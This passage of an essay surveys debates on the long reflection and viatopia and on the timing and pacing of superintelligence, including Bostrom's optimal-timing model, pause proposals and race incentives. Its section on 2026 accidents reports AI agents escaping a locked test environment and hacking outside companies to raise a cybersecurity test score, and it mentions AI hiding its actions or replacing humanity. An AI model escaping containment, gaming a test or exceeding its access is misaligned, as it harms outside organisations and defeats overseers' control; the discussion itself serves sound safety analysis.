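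Part of the dispute is about values. Hanson has described a future economy run by computer emulations of human brains, which he calls the Age of Em. He preferred it, even without constraints, to a reflection that never ended, and said that the Age of Em contains a great deal of what he values. One participant in the discussion found an endless reflection worrying, but still preferred it to extinction or to an unconstrained economy of that kind.

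Expiry dates would help with Hanson's second worry. If the restrictions lapse unless countries renew them, a small group can't keep them going for ever. But if every country has to agree to each renewal, a small group can end them too soon. Renewal by majority vote would prevent a small group from doing either, but the majority would need a way to make the other countries comply.

### Before or after superintelligence

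Stocker thinks Ord's stages can't happen in the order he gives. Removing the risk of nuclear war might take a global government, or one power with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. Creating either would be the sort of momentous decision that people were supposed to reflect on first. According to the EA Forum's *Long reflection* entry, this trade-off between safety and open options may mean that separating the two stages makes no sense.

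Stocker also expects someone to break the agreement. If the first to reach the stars can keep them, waiting is risky, and it becomes riskier the more each side expects the others to cheat. Suppose each of ten countries has a 0.1% chance of breaking the agreement in any year. The agreement would have a 61% chance of lasting fifty years, but only about one chance in 22,000 of lasting a thousand. Lasting that long would take much stronger enforcement, and Stocker thinks only authoritarian institutions could provide it.

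A much shorter reflection would avoid most of this. Stocker considers a computer the size of a planet, which could in theory carry out 10⁴² operations a second. All the thinking humans have ever done may come to about 10³⁶ operations, so the machine could match it in a millionth of a second. In his essay, MacAskill also allows that superintelligence could make reflection quick, so he doesn't require viatopia to last long. But Stocker argues that people would first have to build the machine, and could ruin the future while doing so.

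Ord, by contrast, always imagined the reflection taking place before superintelligence. He sees no need to accept the risk of building it early, and would rely on safer tools, such as software that checks mathematical proofs. He thinks the reflection should ideally take thousands of years. Reflecting first would require people to restrain a valuable technology for a very long time, but if superintelligence comes first, they have to survive its arrival and keep power widely shared without the reflection that was meant to guide them.

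More time might not be enough. In *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026), Wei Dai, who writes on the philosophy of AI, proposes renaming the long reflection because "reflection" suggests that people mainly lack time to think. He says people are also bad at philosophy without realising it, are easy to manipulate, and often use moral views to compete for status. He hopes that people have somehow made moral progress over thousands of years despite these flaws, and could continue if nobody gained the power to stop them.

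Ord agreed with so much of this that he regards the two proposals as parts of the same thing, but he and Dai still differ on the order. Dai thinks humanity will be secure only once most of the correction is complete, because until then flawed people could derail the process or end it early out of overconfidence. If Dai is right, the first years of a reflection are among its most dangerous. Ord would deal with the present dangers before starting to reflect.

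### Who decides whether society is on track

MacAskill defines viatopia using the probabilities a highly intelligent, well-informed observer would assign. We have no such observer, and people who disagree about the destination may also disagree about whether they are getting closer to it. Mathers asked why people who are bad at describing utopia would be better at describing viatopia.

MacAskill partly answers this with his comparison to education. People with very different plans can agree that literacy is useful, and societies with different ideals can agree that they need to avoid war. The reply is weaker for the steering conditions. MacAskill wants better arguments to win over time, but as Dai commented, people disagree strongly about which arguments are better. Dai thinks the solution may require a breakthrough in understanding how philosophy works, one so convincing that everyone accepts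 it.

Reflection may also reach different conclusions depending on how people go about it. A reader of Dai's essay pointed out that someone who sets out to learn everything still has to learn it in some order, and what they learn first affects how they understand the rest. Stocker doubts there is a single answer. He follows the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who thought some genuine values conflict, so no society can realise them all. A long debate might then end with several good ways to live and no argument for choosing one over the others.

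People could reject some arrangements without knowing which future to aim for. A society is probably off track if one group can silence its critics or if nobody can remove its rulers. These tests resemble Popper's, and they are easier to apply than a test for being on track. But a free society could pass them while contentedly making a subtle mistake.

If there are several good ways to live, societies could try more than one. Robert Nozick described a "meta-utopia" of many communities, each with its own ideal. People may leave their community, and no community may impose its ideal on anyone else. MacAskill mentions this as another possible viatopia. A proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum combines similar local experiments with a budget for the most urgent problems and viatopia as a shared direction. Its author thought the shared direction would be the hardest part, because common values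 usually grow out of history, but cited the United Nations Charter as proof that countries can share some aims without becoming alike.

The proposal makes good use of piecemeal reform, because people can copy what works elsewhere and the budget deals with suffering that can't wait. Suppose ten communities each try an arrangement worth a random amount between 0 and 1. The best will be worth 0.91 on average, compared with 0.5 for a single attempt. But if each experiment also carries a 1% risk of destroying everyone, and the communities run a new round every generation, the chance of surviving ten rounds is only 37%. Communities can safely experiment with schools or taxes, but they would need a common authority to stop experiments with engineered viruses. This raises Hanson's question about who controls everyone else again, on a smaller scale.

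### How demanding viatopia is

In a footnote, MacAskill counts a society as a viatopia if its expected value is at least 50% of the value of a guaranteed best feasible future. This sets a standard for when a society's prospects are good enough. The standard is comparative in Hurka's sense because it depends on how good the best feasible future would be.

How hard it is for a society to qualify as a viatopia depends on the moral view used to judge it. MacAskill's illustrative figures for the present, an 80% chance of survival and flourishing at 10%, give an expected value of 0.08, so society's prospects would have to improve more than sixfold to qualify. Someone who thinks surviving societies will usually achieve 80% of the best feasible value gets 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so for them the present world is already a viatopia and needs no new direction. The word can therefore hide the disagreement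 about flourishing that it was supposed to help people work around.

A society with a 50% chance of the best feasible future and a 50% chance of extinction would also just meet the threshold, even though MacAskill lists a very low risk of catastrophe among the goods a viatopia should have. His alternative definition, for people who don't think value can be measured on a scale, requires a very high probability of a near-best future and a very low probability of an astronomically bad one. This definition would exclude that society and seems closer to what the rest of his essay describes, but it is far more demanding.

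On either definition, viatopia is a threshold for the present stage only. If a society at 0.5 could reach 0.9 without giving anything up, MacAskill's argument would not justify staying at 0.5. He satisfices as a method, as Simon did, but still aims for the best feasible future. That is why he cares so much about keeping options open, which would matter less to someone content to stay at the waystation.

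A reader of Forethought's newsletter suggested going further, with a society that always treats its answers as provisional and never settles on a final vision. This would protect it from permanently adopting a mistake it had taken for a discovery. But it still couldn't avoid every irreversible choice. Stars burn out whether or not anyone uses them, and some projects require commitments that later generations can't undo. Refusing all such commitments would mean choosing a future without those projects.

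## When to build superintelligence: the best date or a careful pace

Ord wants humanity to reflect before it builds superintelligence, while others expect superintelligence to make the reflection quick. Companies are already trying to build it, so governments and developers have to choose a pace before anyone has settled that argument. They could try to calculate the best date, or they could go only as fast as they can without making irreversible mistakes.

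*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) calculates when it would be best to build superintelligence. The results surprised readers who knew Bostrom for maxipok, because his earlier work implied that even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it made existential catastrophe less likely. He reaches a different answer in the new paper because he considers only people alive now, which philosophers call a person-affecting approach. He left future generations for a possible later paper and wrote that his results don't support any particular policy on their own.

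### Roulette or surgery

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery, whereas critics often compare it to Russian roulette. Someone who refuses to play roulette is safe, but a patient who refuses the operation dies of the disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom expects a superintelligence that shares human aims to find cures for disease and ageing.

His first calculation allows only two choices, launching superintelligence now or never. Without it, people have about 40 years left on average. With it, they might keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

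(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below 97%.

That figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%. By this calculation, a 3% chance of 1,400 years is also better than a guaranteed 40, though very few people would choose it. Bostrom concedes that hardly anyone would toss a coin between doubling their remaining life and dying at once, and his later models allow for this.

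### What a year of waiting costs

People can also wait to build superintelligence while researchers make AI safer. Each day 170,000 people die, which adds up to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.8% of everyone alive. For people alive today, waiting another year is therefore worthwhile only if it cuts the risk of catastrophe by more than about 0.8 percentage points.

Suppose the risk is 20% and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. If developers launch now, everyone has an 80% chance of surviving the launch. If they wait a year, the risk falls to 18% and 99.2% of people are still alive, so the chance of living to see a successful launch is 0.992 × 0.82 = 81.3%. Each further year removes less risk than the one before. The best time to launch is in about ten years, when the risk is 7% and the overall chance is 86%.

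For the same case, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* recommends waiting eight months. The main reason for the difference is that Bostrom's model assumes 2.5% of people die each year, the constant rate that gives an average of 40 more years of life. At that rate, waiting a year gives 0.975 × 0.82 = 79.95%, slightly worse than launching now. But most people alive today will die decades from now, in old age. A constant rate gets the average right but places many of those deaths too early, so it makes the next few years of waiting look about three times as deadly as they are. Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on his exact numbers, but this simplification matters to anyone citing the paper against a five-year pause, because it alone can change the answer from months to years.

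### A threshold for risk

The model's best date is really a level of risk. Let *P* be the risk of catastrophe if developers launch now, and *s* the rate at which safety work shrinks it. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40) and *m*₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400). Waiting reduces the risk at a rate of *sP*. Meanwhile people die at a rate of *m*₀, and each of them would have had a 1 − *P* chance of surviving the launch. People also enjoy some ordinary life while they wait, which is worth *m*₁ on the same scale. Waiting is worthwhile as long as

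*sP* + *m*₁ > *m*₀(1 − *P*),

so developers should launch once the risk has fallen to

*P* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *s*).

If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, *s* is about 0.105 and the threshold is 19%. The table gives thresholds for other rates, with the waits Bostrom reports.

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Launch once the risk is down to | Wait if it starts at 5% | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
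|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

In the model, the best wait is longest when safety work moves at an intermediate speed. When the work is fast, the risk soon becomes small, so developers needn't wait long. When it is very slow, waiting reduces the risk so little that going ahead is the best choice in the model, even at a 69% risk of killing everyone.

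As in the numerical search example, the threshold is the result of an optimising calculation and changes with the inputs. Nobody has judged that a 19% risk of human extinction is good enough. A person who satisfices as an aim would first set an acceptable risk, perhaps 1%, and then wait as long as it took for the risk to fall to that level.

### How far the answer moves

Bostrom then adds the assumptions that each year of life counts for 3% less than the one before, that life after a successful launch would be twice as good, and that an extra year matters less to someone who already has a very long life ahead.

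| Assumptions, each row adding to the one above | Risk 20%, falling by 10% a year | Risk 50%, falling by 1% a year | Risk 50%, falling by 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 8 months | Launch now | 3.9 years |
| Later years count for less | 2.6 years | 29 years | 3.9 years |
| Life afterwards is twice as good | Launch now | Launch now | 3.2 years |
| Extra years matter less in a long life | 1.1 years | 4.4 years | 3.6 years |

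If safety work is fast, the best wait before building superintelligence hardly changes with the assumptions. If it is slow, the best wait goes from nothing to 29 years, back to nothing and then to 4.4 years as the assumptions change, and those assumptions are partly matters of taste. The optimum in climate economics shifts in a similar way, but economists had measurements of past warming to work with. Nobody has measured how fast safety work reduces the risk from superintelligence, or what that risk is now.

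Bostrom also expects a burst of safety progress once AGI exists, because researchers can then examine the system itself and use it to help with their work. Before that, they can study only weaker systems. In one of his scenarios, AGI is ready today, and safety work removes risk at 70% a year for about the first four months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for the five years after that, and 2% a year from then on.

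Whether the risk starts at 20% or 50%, the best pause in this scenario is 1.3 years, exactly as long as the two fast periods last. The length of the pause therefore follows almost directly from a guess about how research will go. Bostrom's general advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is more persuasive than the figure. If researchers learn most once they have the finished system, a pause at that stage improves safety more than an equally long one earlier.

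Developers also won't know the true risk. In his last model, the risk could be anything from 1% to 99% when AGI first becomes available, and developers run a test whenever safety work has cut it by another fifth. A system with a 30% risk has a 30% chance of failing each test, so the tests are better at exposing very risky systems than at telling a 10% risk from a 20% one. The best policy is to launch soon if the results are good and keep working if they are bad. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait by about a year. In another, it shortens the wait by two years and raises the average risk at launch from 15.4% to 16.9%, because developers with good results launch sooner.

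A policy like this leaves the date open, much as a supporter of careful pacing would, but the two differ in how much risk they would allow after a good test result. Bostrom adds that the tests are useful only if the people in charge base their decision on the results.

The best time to launch also depends on a person's age and health. Someone who is old or seriously ill may not live through a long pause, while a healthy 20-year-old has time to wait. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to people who are badly off would usually favour an earlier launch. But society could help ill people without superintelligence. If medicine cut the death rate to the post-launch level before the launch, the best pause for a 50% starting risk in the scenario above would grow from 1.3 years to 6.3. Bostrom doubts that this will happen quickly, because new treatments need long trials.

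### When future generations count

For humanity as a whole, the main danger of waiting is that other threats, such as engineered pandemics, could end civilisation in the meantime. The ordinary deaths of individuals matter less from this perspective, because new people are born and civilisation continues. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, concluded that delay tends to reduce the total risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all the others, and to increase it if not.

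Suppose, as in the earlier case, that the risk from AI starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, but the aim is now to maximise the chance that humanity survives. If other threats have a 0.1% chance of ending civilisation each year, the best wait is about 29 years, by which time the risk from AI is below 1%. If that chance is 1% each year, the best wait falls to about eight years.

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) is an earlier calculation of this kind. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and he found that people who cared only about their own survival should accept a higher risk. He therefore worried that sharing safety techniques might not always reduce existential risk, because selfish developers could respond to a safer system by launching it sooner.

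*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* disputes how much an AI takeover would harm future generations. If AI systems replaced humanity, it would be a disaster for the eight billion people alive today, but the AI systems might continue with a civilisation of their own. The loss would then fall on the present generation and might not be astronomical. This argument holds only if the AI civilisation contains something of value, such as conscious minds with good lives.

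Most of the objections readers raised to Bostrom concerned the future people he left out. In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader argued that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have staked everything on tiny chances of immortality and might have driven humanity extinct. Bostrom replied that the person-affecting view was worth studying separately because it could be part of a more plausible outlook. He added that governments spend far more on present citizens than on people who may live thousands of years from now. The reader accepted this but said that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if humanity dies out.

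Jan Kulveit objected that the model ignores much of what living people want, including happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end. Bostrom thought that concern for relatives might roughly cancel out, since people have parents who need cures soon as well as children who could wait. His reply doesn't address the wish for humanity to continue, which Bostrom said belonged in the later analysis.

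In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom thinks most ordinary people would reject even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. He would require consent from a solid majority of the world's population before anyone built superintelligence. Bostrom's surgery comparison strengthens this objection, because a surgeon asks the patient before operating even when the operation is clearly in the patient's interest. Bostrom agrees that the patient decides, and has answered a similar complaint by saying that an analysis can inform a choice without settling who should make it.

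### Proposals for a careful pace

Anthropic has described a more modest aim in *Claude's Constitution*, the document it published in January 2026 to describe how its AI model Claude should think and behave. It writes that humanity doesn't have to get everything about the transition to powerful AI right, but "we do need to avoid irrecoverable mistakes". Like maxipok, this sets a standard well below the best outcome and leaves later people free to improve on the result. The standard doesn't specify how fast to develop powerful AI. In the same passage, Anthropic calls its work a "calculated bet" that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it's better to have safety-focused companies among the leaders.

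On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Zvi reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that both companies had endorsed the letter.

The signatories were worried about AI systems that do AI research, which could speed up progress under intense competition. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing such work. Fortune (2026) found the letter's wording careful and slightly vague. The signatories asked for the ability to slow down but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, so they didn't need to say what would end a slowdown. That probably made it easier for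 people who disagreed about when to slow down to sign the same letter.

Governments can already hold back individual products. Fortune reports that in 2026 Anthropic's two newest models were unavailable for several weeks because of export controls, and that OpenAI delayed and restricted its release of GPT-5.6 after officials raised concerns. Neither measure would stop a company from training models internally.

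In September 2026 Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay calling for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the companies to coordinate their pace, and for governments to cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators without waiting for its rivals. Evaluators could tell everyone whether a company's safeguards work, which would make a shared standard easier to enforce, but someone would still have to set that standard.

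OpenAI has called for a safety case before frontier training runs. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. Engineers have long used them for nuclear plants and aircraft. Each delay would last until the developer had made an acceptable case, so its length would depend on how well safety work was going. Waiting for an acceptable case is satisficing in Simon's sense. Its effect depends on who judges the case, because a company judging its own will be tempted to accept a weak one.

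Others want development to stop until people understand what they are doing. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* describes an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, that had gathered over 50,000 signatures. The letter calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do so safely and controllably. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligence to kill everyone if anyone builds it soon, propose a global treaty with no end date. Bostrom notes that even they seem to favour building it after a very long delay.

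The stricter view has an advantage over the model, because nobody needs to estimate the risk before deciding to stop. It is enough that the main considerations are still unclear. Deciding when to end the halt is harder, because someone has to say which considerations are the main ones and whether people now understand them. Researchers could probably recognise some progress, such as a reliable way to tell whether an AI system is deceiving its developers. But people may never agree on what a good future would be, and then a halt that waited for agreement would be permanent. Even during a fifty-year halt, roughly half the people alive today would die.

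### Caution and competition

Holden Karnofsky's *How to make the best of the most important century?* describes two ways of thinking about the arrival of very powerful AI. In the "caution" frame, the worst outcomes come from rushing. The greatest danger is an AI with its own aims, followed by a world in which rival powers with advanced technology expand and fight as fast as they can. Karnofsky would prefer countries to negotiate, and ideally to put off irreversible steps while everyone reflects. In the "competition" frame, who develops the technology first matters most, since that country or company may make many of the crucial decisions.

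People who worry about competition and people who worry about haste often favour opposite actions. The first group may want to speed up a trustworthy developer, which looks reckless to the second. Karnofsky took both worries seriously but feared that people would give too much weight to competition. He thought that beating the bad guys is more exciting than avoiding a shared accident, that people are too confident about who the good guys are, and that speeding up a favoured company can be very profitable.

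An example shows how the frames can pull against each other. Suppose a careful developer is ahead. If it launches now, the risk of catastrophe is 20%, and if it takes another year the risk is 10%. If a rival launches first, the risk is 30%. When the delay gives the rival a 40% chance of getting there first, the overall risk is

0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 30% = 18%,

so slowing down still helps. When the chance is 60%, the overall risk is 22% and slowing down makes things worse. The answer changes at 50%. It also changes if the developer is less careful than it believes, which was one of Karnofsky's worries. If the rival would be no more dangerous, the developer has no safety reason to hurry at all.

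A developer acting alone can slow down only while its lead lasts. Bostrom considers this type of pause relatively attractive because it needs no new authority and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he estimates current leads at a few months, and in his own scenario he recommends pausing for more than a year. A shorter pause could still achieve much of the risk reduction, since in that scenario the risk falls from 20% to about 14% in the first four months and to about 10% by the end of the recommended pause.

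Competition can also make companies go faster than any of them wants, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) argued. Suppose two companies compete for a prize worth 100, and both get nothing if there is a catastrophe. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if both are careful, 25% if one races and 40% if both do. If only one races, it takes 80% of the prize. Otherwise they split it equally.

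| | The other is careful | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected gain from being careful** | 45 | 15 |
| **Expected gain from racing** | 60 | 30 |

Each company does better by racing, whatever the other does, but when both race, each gets 30 instead of the 45 it would get if both were careful. An agreement to be careful would help both, provided each could check that the other was keeping it. A fairer split of the prize would also help. If a company that raced alone won only 55% of the prize, it would get 41, so neither company would gain by racing against a careful rival.

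Anthropic's policy shows this pressure. The company had once pledged to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that unconditional pledge, and would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The change makes sense if AI development is seen as a competition, because a company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful one. But the change also gives rivals less reason to stop, because they can't count on Anthropic to do the same.

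A government could change these incentives, but President Donald Trump has refused to slow AI and vowed in September 2026 never to stifle the industry. That leaves the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" without the help they asked for from the American government, which is best placed to give it. Other countries could still develop ways to check what happens in large computing centres, which would make a later agreement quicker to reach.

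Even a government that wanted to slow down could do it badly. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists more than a dozen ways a pause might backfire. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it matters. An exemption for national security could move development into secret military projects. If chips and algorithms keep improving during a ban, AI could advance explosively when the ban ends. An international ban would need strong enforcement, which again raises Hanson's worry about global control. It could also become permanent, because each generation of leaders prefers to wait a little longer.

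These are reasons to design a pause carefully, and several of them suggest how. An expiry date, for instance, would make a pause less likely to become permanent. Bostrom gives the example of the United States and China suspending their largest training runs for a limited time, with inspectors checking that the computing centres are idle. He thinks such an agreement might avoid some of the dangers of a total ban.

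### Mistakes that looked avoidable

The accidents of 2026 suggest that even avoiding irrecoverable mistakes takes more skill than people might expect. It sounds much easier than finding the best date, because it seems to require only that people recognise what would be disastrous and not do it.

In July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two outside companies. According to Axios, the agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic disclosed that its models had also broken into outside organisations' systems during misconfigured tests. People don't need a theory of the ideal future to recognise that a hacking test shouldn't reach real companies. The developers knew about this danger, had tried to prevent it and were among the most experienced in the world.

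OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its own model training, and that society might need time to "harden" before more capable systems arrive. So the accident led to the kind of correction Popper hoped for. This was possible because the damage was limited and people found out about it. A more capable system might do much more damage, or hide what it had done.

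Avoiding every serious mistake also becomes harder the more chances there are to make one. If a developer runs 1,000 dangerous tests a year and each has a 99.9% chance of staying contained, the chance that they all stay contained is 37%. If each has a 99.999% chance, that rises to 99%. Few escapes would be catastrophic, but any could be if the system were capable enough. Every developer has to succeed, so a careful company can't make up for a careless one.

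People also disagree about which mistakes are obvious. Yudkowsky and Soares think building superintelligence soon is plainly an irrecoverable mistake, but waiting is also irrecoverable for someone who will die next year of a disease that superintelligence might have cured. Karnofsky cites an informal survey of about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. Some put the chance that AI systems with the wrong aims would drastically worsen the future below 5%, and others put it above 95%. People with such different estimates could all agree to avoid irrecoverable mistakes and still disagree about whether to train the next model.

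The aim can still guide smaller decisions that don't depend on those estimates. Developers can check that a test environment is closed, have outsiders check it again, and stop a run when a system does something it shouldn't. These steps take days or weeks, and they make sense whether the risk of catastrophe is 5% or 95%. The decision is harder when the checks keep failing and a rival is close behind, because a developer that means to avoid irrecoverable mistakes then has to be willing to lose the race.
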